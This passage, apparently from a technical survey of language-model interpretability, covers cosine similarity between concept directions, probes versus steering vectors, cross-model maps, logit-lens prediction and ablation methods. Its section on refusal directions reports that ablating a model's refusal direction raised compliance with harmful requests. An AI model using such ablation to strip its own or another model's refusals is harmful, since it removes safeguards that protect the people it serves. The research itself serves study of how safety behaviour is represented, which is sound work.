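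Repeatedly shuffling the labels, recomputing both directions and recording the spread of the cosines gives a realistic chance level without requiring the effective dimension. The shuffled directions must be computed with the same method as the real ones. Probe weights, for example, need a baseline from probes trained on shuffled labels, because they tend to lie along directions of low variance, while mean differences tend to lie along directions of high variance.

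### Shared baselines and noisy estimates

Suppose someone computes a direction for nurses and a direction for teachers, each time by subtracting the average activation of users who state no profession. Write μ_N, μ_T and μ_0 for the three averages, measured from the overall centre of the data, and suppose they are perpendicular and have the same length r. Then

(μ_N − μ_0)·(μ_T − μ_0) = r²

Both differences have squared length 2r², so their cosine is 0.5. The nurse and teacher averages are orthogonal, but the two directions overlap because both are measured from the same baseline. If the baseline is twice as far from the centre as the other two averages, the cosine rises to 0.8. Using fresh baseline examples from the same class doesn't help, because both directions still share that class. Two remedies are to use contrasts without a common class, or to compare the cosine with those of many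 other concepts that have the same baseline.

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied all 28 pairings of eight European languages. They computed a contrast for each pairing, which is the average difference between the output vectors of translated words. The near-perpendicular directions they found were mostly between contrasts with no language in common. Of the 378 pairs of contrasts, 168 do share a language. English–French and English–German, for example, would be expected to have a cosine of about 0.5 even if the three languages were unrelated. Their method also includes whitening, which rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction. Marinov and colleagues note that whitening can itself make directions near-perpendicular in a high-dimensional space. They therefore give more weight to which pairs are not near-perpendicular,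 and these largely match known relations between languages.

Noise in the estimated directions lowers their cosine, whereas a shared baseline raises it. Suppose a true mean difference has length 1, the variances of all coordinates within a class add up to 50, and we estimate the difference from 50 examples per class. The squared length of the error is then about 2 × 50/50 = 2. Two independent estimates of the same direction have a dot product of about 1 and squared lengths of about 3, so their cosine is only about 0.33. If two different concepts have a true cosine of 0.6, estimates made this way will have a cosine of about 0.2.

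Psychologists have long corrected correlations between noisy test scores for this effect, and the same correction works here. Split the examples of each concept into two halves and compute a direction from each, A₁ and A₂ for one concept and B₁ and B₂ for the other. Then

corrected cosine = cos(A₁, B₁) / √( cos(A₁, A₂) · cos(B₁, B₂) )

In the example this is 0.2/0.33, which recovers the true 0.6. The halves have to be independent, so paraphrases of one request belong in the same half. If the directions estimated from the two halves of a concept's data barely overlap, the denominator is close to zero and the corrected value is useless, which shows that the data can't settle the question. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiments, this correction would matter more for probe weights than for mean differences, whose repeated estimates were nearly identical.

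### The Bashkir refusal direction

Most comparisons use one layer, usually the one where one concept's direction works best. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) computed separate refusal directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for English, Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. At layer 30, the layer used for English, the Belarusian direction was closely aligned with the English one. The Bashkir direction's cosine with the English one was about −0.01, so those two directions appear unrelated there.

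Ivanova then compared the directions at every layer and at each of the last five token positions. Similarity to the English direction peaked at layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and at layers 20 to 25 for Tajik. Ivanova concludes that the model encodes a signal relevant to refusal in these languages, but at a different depth.

Noise is a rival explanation. The model complied with 88% of harmful requests in Bashkir before any intervention, so the difference between harmful and harmless Bashkir requests may contain very little refusal. The two classes were also poorly separated. Their silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, distinct clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.046, compared with 0.356 for English. Machine translation could have blurred them further. Ablating the Bashkir direction didn't make the model more compliant even in Bashkir, where compliance fell to 72%. A peak picked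 from many layers and positions also tends to be high, as a nearest-neighbour cosine does, because it is the largest of many noisy values. Ivanova studied only one model. Split-half cosines at each layer would help decide between the two explanations.

The English direction affects refusal in Bashkir, even though its cosine with the direction estimated from Bashkir text is −0.01. Ivanova found that ablating the English direction raised compliance with harmful Bashkir requests from 88% to 98%, and adding it lowered compliance to 41%. In either case, then, the low cosine doesn't show that refusal in Bashkir uses a different direction.

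### Fitted maps between models

Two models don't share coordinates, so the cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other is meaningless without a map between their activations. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, compared refusal directions between transformers and attention-free models, such as the state-space model Falcon-Mamba. Without a map, the cosine was 0.01. They ran the same harmful and harmless prompts through both models and fitted a linear map that predicts one model's activations from the other's. With this map, the cosine on held-out data was 0.95. It fell to 0.17 when they fitted the map on mismatched prompts.

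But the fitted map also turned random source directions into directions with cosines of up to 0.515 to the target's refusal direction. The map's outputs are combinations of the target activations it was fitted on, half from harmful prompts and half from harmless ones. Harmfulness is therefore a major source of variation in the fitting data, and many directions come out of the map partly aligned with it. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that geometric similarity is unreliable evidence in comparisons between architectures.

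Bosco and Srinivasan put more trust in a map that can only rotate, because they think it cannot create a direction that wasn't there. This seems too strong. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has more than eight million adjustable angles, and if harmfulness dominates the variation in both models, the best-fitting rotation will line up the two harm directions almost automatically. Probe transfer is better evidence. When they left one category of prompts out of the fit, the rotated probe had an AUROC of 0.75 in the hardest case, close to the 0.78 of the target model's own probe. In another test, a rotation fitted on mismatched prompts gave 0.33.

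The rotated directions also depended heavily on preprocessing. On raw activations, the direction rotated from Llama had a cosine of 0.68 with Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction, and the one from Mistral had a cosine of 0.35. After Bosco and Srinivasan standardised the activations, dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation, both cosines rose to 0.998.

### Angles depend on coordinates

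Standardising stretches some axes more than others, which changes the angles between vectors. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If we stretch the first axis threefold, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine similarity is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

Probe weights change in the opposite way. To give the same scores on the stretched activations, a probe needs a first weight one third as large. Two probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) then become (1/3, 1) and (1/3, −1), and their cosine goes from 0 to −0.8. This change of units makes the mean differences look aligned and the probes look opposed, although each probe gives every example the same score as before.

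The wide angle between weights and patterns depends just as much on units, and it disappears if we rescale the activations so that the scatter within each class is equal in all directions. Such rescaling doesn't change the dot product w·v between a probe's weights w and a steering vector v, because the changes to w and v cancel. If the dot product is zero, steering along v leaves the probe's score unchanged in any coordinates.

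Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, build a general requirement on this. Some changes to a model's weights alter its internal activations but leave its outputs the same for every input. If a quantity changes under one of them, it can't be a property of the function the model computes, only of one way of writing that function down. A claim about representations should therefore name the transformations that it treats as mere changes of description, and it should remain true under all of them. Yao and colleagues work out what common quantities can withstand:

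- Any invertible linear map, with or without a shift, preserves the dimension of a subspace and whether one subspace contains another.
- Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling also preserve cosines and principal angles.
- Rotations and reflections without scaling also preserve lengths, and with them the strength of a steering vector.

The permitted transformations depend on where in the model we measure. An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for each position and uses their dot products to decide how much attention to pay. If we triple the first coordinate of every query and divide the first coordinate of every key by three, the dot products and the model's behaviour stay the same, but the cosines between keys change. The model's behaviour therefore doesn't determine the cosine between two keys. Yao and colleagues show that this problem remains, in a restricted form,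 in models that encode position by rotating queries and keys. The rescaling doesn't affect the residual stream, so it isn't an objection to measuring cosines there.

In a transformer without normalisation layers, we could apply any invertible matrix to the residual stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get exactly the same behaviour with different angles. Current language models have normalisation layers, which scale each activation to a standard length before a layer reads it, and these rule out most such changes. Suppose we stretch the first axis threefold, so that the activations (1, 1) and (0, 1) become (3, 1) and (0, 1). Scaling them to length one gives about (0.95, 0.32) and (0, 1). If the next layer undoes the stretch, it gets (0.32, 0.32) and (0, 1), but without the stretch it would have received (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). No fixed matrix can correct this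 for all activations, because the error depends on the activation. Only transformations that change all lengths by the same factor avoid this error, and those preserve cosines.

This reply works for cosines within the residual stream of one model. It doesn't cover keys and queries, comparisons between models, or a researcher's own decision to standardise the data. It also doesn't make the raw angle the one that matters to the next layer. After fixing the length, a normalisation layer usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. If that factor is 3 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second, then directions that are perpendicular in the stream reach the next layer with a cosine of 0.8. Someone has to choose between these angles, and the architecture doesn't make the choice. (The causal inner product of Park and colleagues is another option.)

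Yao and colleagues also consider the objection that people study one particular trained model, and the angles between its directions are facts about that model. They agree, but reply that if an angle depends on how the model is parameterised, anyone who wants to generalise from it must first show that it is stable across training runs.

### What to report with a cosine

Suppose a research group reports a cosine of 0.31 between the direction for "works in health care" and the direction for harmful requests. That number alone could reflect a shared direction, a shared baseline or no meaningful relationship. To interpret it, a reader needs to know the layer, the token position, which classes the group subtracted, whether the directions are mean differences or probe weights, and whether the group standardised the activations. The reader also needs to know whether 0.31 was the only cosine the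 group computed or the highest of forty.

The group should then report numbers for comparison. Suppose 0.31 is the cosine between half-sample estimates of the profession and harmfulness directions, and the two half-sample estimates of the same direction have a cosine of 0.8 for profession and 0.7 for harmfulness. Correcting for noise in the estimates raises 0.31 to 0.41. Suppose also that shuffled labels give half-sample cosines with a standard deviation of 0.12, and that the direction for long versus short requests has a corrected cosine of 0.35 with the harmfulness direction. The overlap between profession and harmfulness is then probably not noise, but it is barely larger than the overlap between request length and harmfulness.

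## Does the direction that reads a concept also steer it?

Park and colleagues prove that, for concepts that meet certain conditions, we can compute the direction that steers a concept at a model's last layer from the direction that reads it. Their theorem is the best reason to expect probe directions to steer. But even under those conditions the two directions are usually not parallel, and at earlier layers we can find out how they relate only by experiment.

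### Reading and steering at the last layer

The theorem covers concepts whose values depend only on the next word. For example, "king" is English and male, and "reine" is French and female. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently, so that each combination of values has its own word. Gender and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

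Park and colleagues assume that the output vectors of such words differ in a regular way: u_queen − u_king, u_woman − u_man and all similar differences are positive multiples of one vector r, the reading vector for gender. The log-ratio of two next words then becomes

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = α (r·h)

where α is a positive number that depends on the word pair. So r works as a probe, and correlations in a training set can't mislead it. If French texts were mostly about men, a trained probe for language could pick up gender too, but r comes from the output vectors alone.

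Adding a multiple of a vector s to the activation h changes the log-ratio for gender in proportion to r·s. The log-ratio for any separable concept Z, with reading vector r_Z, changes in proportion to r_Z·s. A vector that steers only gender therefore needs r·s > 0 and r_Z·s = 0 for every separable Z. If there are d − 1 separable concepts whose reading vectors, together with r, span the whole space, only one direction meets these conditions.

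The direction that changes one concept's score without changing another's can differ from the reading vector r. Suppose activations have two dimensions and the reading vectors are (1, 0) for gender and (0.6, 0.8) for language. Steering one unit along (1, 0) raises the gender score by 1, the most any step of that length can, but it also raises the language score by 0.6. Steering one unit along (0.8, −0.6), which is 37 degrees away, raises the gender score by 0.8 and leaves the language score unchanged.

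Nobody can list thousands of separable concepts, so Park and colleagues add a statistical assumption. If we draw a word at random from the vocabulary and learn that it is French, we learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They therefore assume that s_W·u and s_Z·u, the components of a random word's output vector along the steering vectors of two separable concepts W and Z, are uncorrelated. Let U be the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the vocabulary. The assumption then says that U s_W is perpendicular to every s_Z. But the reading vector r_W is also perpendicular to every s_Z, by the conditions above. With d mutually separable concepts, only one line is perpendicular to all d − 1 of the other steering vectors, so U s_W and r_W both lie on it. Up to scale,

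s_W = U⁻¹ r_W

The corresponding way to measure angles is the causal inner product, which replaces the dot product a·b with a·U⁻¹b. This makes the reading vectors of separable concepts perpendicular. If the output vectors scattered equally in all directions, U would be a multiple of the identity matrix and the reading and steering vectors would be parallel. Otherwise, they are parallel only if r_W lies along a principal axis of U. Training doesn't push U towards the identity, because the training loss depends on the output probabilities, and many different sets of output vectors and activations give the same probabilities.

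Park and colleagues tested the relation on Llama 2 with 27 concepts, such as male to female, singular to plural and French to Spanish. They estimated each reading vector as the average difference over many word pairs. The average is useful only if the individual differences point in similar directions. If n differences of length one have an average pairwise cosine of c, their mean has a squared length of c + (1 − c)/n. With 50 pairs, the mean has a length of 0.71 when c is 0.5 but only 0.14 when c is zero. In the second case, the mean reflects the particular words in the sample. For 26 of the concepts, each pair's difference aligned with the average of the other pairs much better than the differences between random words did. The exception was whole to part, which seems to have no common direction.

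They then multiplied the reading vectors by U⁻¹ and used the results to steer the model. Adding the gender vector after prompts such as "Long live the" raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but barely changed the probability of "King" relative to "king". At the strongest setting, "queen" was the most likely next word and "king" was no longer among the top five.

Most pairs of separable concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. This is weak evidence for the theory because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, reports the same orthogonality almost everywhere, even where it should not appear. The steering result is better evidence, but it covers only the last step of the model. After the last layer, any change in a log-ratio is a dot product with known vectors, so the experiment mainly tests whether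 one vector per concept fits many words.

### Comparing directions at the same side effect

In a middle layer, the log-ratio of two outputs is a nonlinear function of the activation, but a small push changes it approximately linearly. If g is the gradient of the log-ratio with respect to the activation, steering by a small a·v changes the log-ratio by about a(g·v). The gradient g depends on the later layers, while the mean difference m and the discriminant C⁻¹m depend on how activations are distributed at this layer. Their definitions therefore don't require g to align with m or C⁻¹m, although training may have aligned them.

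To find out which direction steers best, we have to decide how hard to push along each one. Pushing equally far is a poor rule, because later layers may amplify one direction much more than another and disturb everything the model does. Sadeghi and Becker instead push along each direction until it causes the same amount of change on unrelated text. They measure this side effect, K, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-word probabilities before steering (p) and after it (q),

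K = average over neutral sentences of Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

summed over all possible next words y. K is zero if steering leaves the predictions on neutral text unchanged.

For a small push, K is approximately ½a²(v·Fv), where the matrix F depends on the model and the neutral sentences. At a fixed K, the strength a is therefore proportional to 1/√(v·Fv), and the steering effect is proportional to

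(g·v) / √(v·Fv)

Suppose one direction has g·v = 1 and v·Fv = 4, and another has g·v = 0.8 and v·Fv = 1. The first has more effect per unit of length, but if we scale both to the same side effect, v·Fv = 1, the first has an effect of 0.5 and the second 0.8.

This expression has the same form as the one the best probe maximises, with g in place of m and F in place of C, so the calculation that gave C⁻¹m for the probe gives F⁻¹g as the best steering direction. At the last layer, g is a multiple of the reading vector r, and F is the covariance of the output vectors, with each word weighted by its predicted probability. Park and colleagues' steering vector U⁻¹r uses the same formula but weights every word equally. Avoiding changes to separable concepts is therefore closely related to limiting the side effect on neutral text.

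### From the probe to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker measured reading and steering along a family of directions in three instruction-tuned models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Each direction is a regularised discriminant, w_λ = (C + λI)⁻¹m, scaled to length one. They varied λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per dimension, and added the mean difference m as the end point. They took all the main measurements at a layer a little before the middle of each model.

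For truthfulness, the probe classified 5,882 answers to TruthfulQA benchmark questions as true or false. The steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, the probe classified 2,000 restaurant and business reviews. The steering prompt was the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones. The permitted side effect was the amount caused by steering with the mean difference at a modest fixed strength.

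| Concept and model | AUROC of the best probe | Steering at λ = τ | Steering at λ = 10τ | Steering at λ = 100τ | Steering at λ = τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.960 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.981 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 | 0.22 |
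| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 0.54 |

The steering columns give each direction's effect as a multiple of the mean difference's effect at the same side effect.

Probes worked best at or near λ = τ and got worse towards the mean difference. The best steering directions lay between 10τ and 316τ, closer to the mean difference than the best probes in all six cases. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21 to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe, which lay at 3τ in LLaMA and Qwen, had 99 to 111% of that effect.

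Much of this pattern follows if the model's behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference, m. The effect of w_λ relative to that of m would then be its cosine with m times the ratio of their permitted strengths. At the probe end of the family, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the side-effect limit allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as along m. With a cosine of 0.3 and a push 1.4 times as hard, for example, the probe would have 42% of the mean difference's effect. Over the whole family, these predictions had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured effects. The probe therefore steers largely because it still contains some of the mean difference.

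The model is approximate. In Qwen, it predicts that the sentiment direction at 100τ will steer 1.19 times as strongly as the mean difference, but the measured figure was 1.51. Some direction perpendicular to the mean difference must therefore also steer. When Sadeghi and Becker chose the best sentiment direction on one set of reviews and tested it on another, it beat the mean difference by 27 to 56%. For truthfulness, the same procedure gained less than 10% in every model.

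In Gemma, the mean difference m reads the concepts poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment, yet steering along it clearly shifted the probabilities of true answers and positive words. Reading along m fails when activations of the same class scatter widely along it. Steering adds the same vector to every activation, so this scatter doesn't interfere with it.

The mean difference and the probe differed less in how well they steered a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker collected six answers from each model to each of 4,000 trivia questions and compared questions for which none of the six was correct with the rest. Steering towards "no correct answer" made the models abstain more often by saying "I don't know". Where the models had given inconsistent wrong answers, abstention rose by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma with the mean difference,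 and by 32, 28 and 18 points with the probe. Random directions with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. The models had already abstained on most questions in the "no correct answer" class, so the probe's labels largely recorded the behaviour that steering was meant to produce. This may be why the two directions did almost equally well.

These pushes are small, with a side effect of only 0.001 to 0.003 nats, and the steering measures record changes in likelihood, which need not change the model's answer. The best steering direction still lay at 3τ or beyond when the permitted side effect was four times larger or smaller. The comparison covers closed-form discriminants but not trained logistic probes, although the two are closely related.

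### Matched texts and other layers

In the main experiment, the sentiment probe read the first 120 words of a review, but steering acted on a shorter prompt with a different ending. This mismatch alone could make the best directions for reading and steering differ, even if they would be the same on identical text. Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the measurements with the probe reading the steering prompt at the token where steering begins. For the truthfulness concept, they removed an instruction that had appeared only in the steering prompts.

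The gap remained in all six cases and widened for sentiment. At λ = τ, the sentiment direction had 22 to 54% of the mean difference's effect, compared with 76 to 100% before matching. The advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. So the sentiment probe had steered well largely because of the mismatch. However, matching also cut the text used to compute each direction to 24 words of review, which lowered the best AUROC by 0.014 to 0.025, and nobody has measured how much of the change comes from the shorter text.

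For truthfulness in Gemma, the result was reversed, and the direction at λ = τ steered 1.30 times as strongly as the mean difference. The mean difference was easy to beat because removing the instruction had cut its effect from 0.56 to 0.19 nats. The best steering directions were still closer to the mean difference than the best probes were, but this case shows that the mean difference does not always steer better than a probe.

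Even when the texts match, reading and steering use different token positions. The truthfulness probe reads the last token of an answer, while steering starts at the last token of the prompt and continues through the answer. A direction may not read the concept equally well at all these positions. When Sadeghi and Becker used directions fitted at the last token to score every token of a text and kept the highest score, the AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10.

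They also tested ten layers in each model, for a total of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. To allow for noise, they compared the ranges of steering and probing directions within one standard error of the best, and these ranges overlapped in four of the 59 cases. They also tried rotating activations towards a direction instead of adding it. Rotation reached the required side effect in four cases, and the result held in all four.

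The sweep also found layers where a concept is easy to read and hard to steer in any direction of the family.

| LLaMA layer (of 32) | Truthfulness: AUROC of best probe | Truthfulness: effect of mean difference | Sentiment: AUROC of best probe | Sentiment: effect of mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
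| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

A probe tells true from false answers almost as well at layer 28 as at layer 10, but truthfulness steering has lost nearly all its effect by layer 28. Each layer had its own limit on side effects, and the limit for truthfulness was higher at layer 28 than at the lowest layer tested, so a smaller push can't explain the loss. Sentiment steering didn't fade, so changes at layer 28 can still affect the output, but the later layers make very little use of the truthfulness direction.

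### Carrying the directions into another model

Probes and steering vectors also behave differently when someone carries them from one model to another. Suppose a matrix M predicts model B's activations from model A's, and a separately fitted matrix N predicts A's from B's. A steering vector is a displacement, so a push of δ in model A corresponds to a push of Mδ in model B. A probe is a set of weights. Since h_A is approximately N h_B plus a constant, the score becomes

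w·h_A ≈ (Nᵀw)·h_B + constant

and the probe's weights in model B are Nᵀw. This is the same opposition as under a change of units.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted such maps on 12,800 neutral texts without concept labels, for all six ordered pairs of their three models. For truthfulness and sentiment, a transferred probe kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. A transferred mean-difference vector kept 44 to 93% of the steering effect of the target model's own vector, and this percentage was lower than the probe's in 11 of 12 comparisons.

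Using the correct rule matters a great deal. LLaMA's truthfulness probe kept 89% of its above-chance performance in Gemma under the probe rule, but 10% under the steering rule. Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness had 62% of the normal steering effect in LLaMA under the steering rule, but steered it slightly the wrong way under the probe rule.

The claim that probes transfer between models better than steering vectors do is less secure. An AUROC near its ceiling hides losses in how well a probe separates the two classes. Measured in standard deviations, transferred probes kept 65 to 79% of the distance between the classes. They beat the steering vectors in 9 of 12 comparisons, but these comparisons aren't independent because they all involve the same three models. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts much worse than neutral text, which could account for part of the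 loss in steering.

The angle between two vectors can be a poor guide to whether they steer the same concept. After transfer to Gemma, the sentiment directions from LLaMA and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, but still had 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that most of the length of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions unrelated to sentiment. If so, the transferred vectors could point away from those directions and still shift sentiment the right way.

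### Directions that later layers ignore

The truthfulness direction at layer 28 of LLaMA fails to steer even though it reads well. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a way to predict such failures. A vector added to the residual stream stays in the running sum, so part of its effect reaches the output directly, and the rest comes from later layers that read it and write something new. If those layers respond to a small push v by adding Bv, for some matrix B, the log-ratio of two next words changes by about

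a (v + Bv)·(u₁ − u₂)

when we leave out the final normalisation. The direct part, a v·(u₁ − u₂), depends only on whether v lines up with the output vectors. A direction that separates two classes of prompt perfectly can be perpendicular to u₁ − u₂, and if later layers also ignore it, steering does nothing.

Billa measures this output alignment with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output vectors to a middle-layer activation. This gives the words the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. A layer's alignment score is the share of prompts for which the correct next word ranks first. The method involves no training, so the score can't benefit from memorised labels as a probe's can.

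In Gemma-2-2B, a model with 26 layers, Billa tested five kinds of prompt, such as "2 + 5 =" and "Paris is the capital of". The alignment score was zero up to layer 15 for all five and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering with mean differences became effective over the same layers. For instance, adding a vector at layer 22 pushed prompts about London towards "Paris" ("Big Ben is located in" continued with "the heart of Paris, France"), but adding one at layer 13 did nothing. Yet a trained linear probe was over 93% accurate at every layer.

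That last figure may overstate how well the probe worked. The steering vectors came from comparing prompts that share one target answer with all the others, and the target group made up between 1 and 12% of each set. If the probe had the same two groups to separate, a classifier that always predicted "other" would have been right 88 to 99% of the time. Sadeghi and Becker's layer sweep is firmer evidence that a concept can be readable where steering fails, because it used AUROC, on which such a classifier would score no better than chance.

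Billa then built 25 two-way concepts with similar prompts and balanced groups. For 24 of them, Billa compared the concept's highest alignment score with the largest increase in the target word's probability under steering. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts with scores near zero, which hardly steer. Among concepts with scores above 0.1, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 in three of the models but only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B. The alignment score works well for identifying concepts that hardly steer, but in some models it is much less informative about the rest.

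One exception is whether a number is odd or even, which had a score of 0.27 although steering raised the target probability by only 0.003. The lens detected the concept, but this particular steering vector pointed elsewhere, ranking the word "odd" 13,440th among all words. Another exception is gender, which had a score of 0.50. Its vector did point at "she", but steering raised the probability by only 0.012. Billa attributes the small increase to a starting probability of about 0.4, but this explanation seems incomplete, since 0.4 leaves plenty of room to rise.

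When the lens misses a concept but a small neural network finds it, Billa describes the concept as nonlinearly encoded. The trained linear probe's results are evidence against that description. If the probe did succeed at those layers, the information was linear there but wasn't aligned with the output vectors. An activation can encode a concept linearly in a form that the final layer can't use.

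### Steering where the logit lens decodes nothing

Output alignment covers only the direct part of the effect. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studies function vectors, which seem to work mainly through the later layers. When a prompt contains worked examples, such as "hot, cold; big, small", the model infers the task and applies it to a new word. A function vector is the average activation at the end of prompts with correct examples minus the average with incorrect ones. Adding it to the model's activations on a prompt without examples often makes the model perform the task.

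Nadaf extracted function vectors for 12 tasks, including antonyms, plurals, capital cities and translation into Spanish, in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Steering was very effective for some tasks, such as plurals, where accuracy was at least 0.845 in every model. For each of the 72 combinations of task and model, Nadaf checked whether the steered model gave the right answer more than 10% of the time, and whether the right answer was among the logit lens's top ten words more than 10% of the time at any layer.

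Only 3 of the 72 cases, all in Mistral models, showed the expected failure, in which the lens could decode the task but the vector could not steer it. In 10 cases steering worked although the lens decoded nothing. When Nadaf applied the lens to the vectors themselves, even those with accuracies above 0.90 favoured an incoherent set of words. So an antonym vector doesn't push towards any particular antonym. It seems to change what later layers do with the word in the prompt, so its effect in the formula above would come from Bv rather than v·(u₁ − u₂).

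Even so, a linear probe could decode the concept that a function vector steers. The logit lens isn't a trained probe. It measures only along the output vectors, and here it was applied to the answer, while the function vector supplies the task. A function vector is a difference between two class averages, so by the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, the concept it steers is linearly decodable, provided the difference isn't an accident of the sample. An accident is unlikely if the vector reliably makes a model perform the task.

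The comparison also favours steering in some ways. Nadaf reports the best steering accuracy over many layers and strengths. For most tasks, a steered answer counts as correct if it appears anywhere in the first few generated tokens, while the lens is scored on only one token. A task whose answers span several tokens could therefore count as steerable but not decodable even if the model represented the whole answer.

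Billa finds that steering works only at late layers, while Nadaf finds that it works best at layers 2 to 8. These results are compatible because the vectors affect the output in different ways. A vector for "Paris" has to raise the probability of one word, and it can do so directly if it lines up with that word's output vector, which happens late in the model. A vector for "give the antonym" has to be added before the layers that look up antonyms. A failed steering experiment at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a direction, unless the experimenter knows which later computation the vector should have affected.

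Cosine similarity didn't help predict which function vectors would work on other wordings of the same task. Nadaf extracted a vector from each of eight wordings of every task, for example "The opposite of hot is" and "antonym(hot) =", and tested it on the other seven. In the base version of Llama, antonym vectors had an accuracy of 0.74 both on their own wording and on the others. Over all tasks, the correlation between the cosine similarity of two vectors and the accuracy of transfer from one wording to the other ranged from −0.20 to 0.13 across the six models. After accounting for the task, cosine similarity explained at most another 1.1% of the variance in transfer accuracy.

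## What does removing a decodable direction show?

Steering tests whether a direction is sufficient, meaning that adding it changes the model's behaviour, and ablation tests whether it is necessary, meaning that removing it changes the behaviour. A direction can pass one test and fail the other.

Suppose two coordinates of an activation are both 1 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, and a later layer makes the model refuse whenever their sum exceeds 0.5. Adding 1 to the first coordinate on a harmless request causes a refusal. If the first coordinate is set to 0 on a harmful request, the model still refuses, because the second coordinate keeps the sum at 1. The same holds with the coordinates swapped. The model uses both coordinates, but either one is sufficient for refusal, so neither is necessary.

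A model may still use a direction even if ablating it has no effect. An effect may mean that the model depends on the direction for the concept, or that the ablation damaged something else.

### Ablating the probe direction or the mean difference

Consider again the two coordinates with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, where the concept raises the average of the first by 1. The best probe has weights proportional to (1, −0.9). After we ablate that direction, the old probe gives every example the same score, so the concept seems to be gone. But the mean difference (1, 0) has only shrunk to

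(1, 0) − 0.743 (0.743, −0.669) = (0.448, 0.497)

which still has 67% of its original length. The standard deviation along this remaining direction is 1.38, so a newly trained probe has an AUROC of 0.63.

Ablating the mean difference instead sets the first coordinate to zero. The second coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, so a new probe can't beat chance. In general, ablating the mean difference makes the class averages equal, and by the equal-means theorem, no linear predictor trained with a convex loss can then do better than a constant prediction.

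The concept can survive ablation within each context. In an earlier example, the profession itself shifted activations by (1, 0), but nurses asked about drugs more often than other users, so the mean difference was (1, 1.2). Ablating that direction leaves the profession's shift at 77% of its original length. Among requests of the same kind, a new probe could still tell nurses from other users, and a later layer could still respond to the difference.

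### Iterative nullspace projection and amnesic probing

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains and ablates probes to remove what a single ablation leaves behind. Belrose and colleagues ran this procedure on BERT for 20 rounds. It normally continues until new probes do no better than always guessing the most common class. In the two-dimensional example, INLP would need two rounds and would delete the whole activation, even though the class averages differ along only one direction.

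Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP in *Amnesic Probing* to test which grammatical properties BERT relies on to predict words. They removed a property from the final activations and measured the loss in accuracy. One control removed the same number of random directions. The other gave BERT the correct labels for the removed property and retrained the prediction step. If accuracy doesn't recover then, INLP has removed more than the property.

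BERT's accuracy was 94% before any removal. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common class) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after INLP | After random removal | After INLP, labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
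| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

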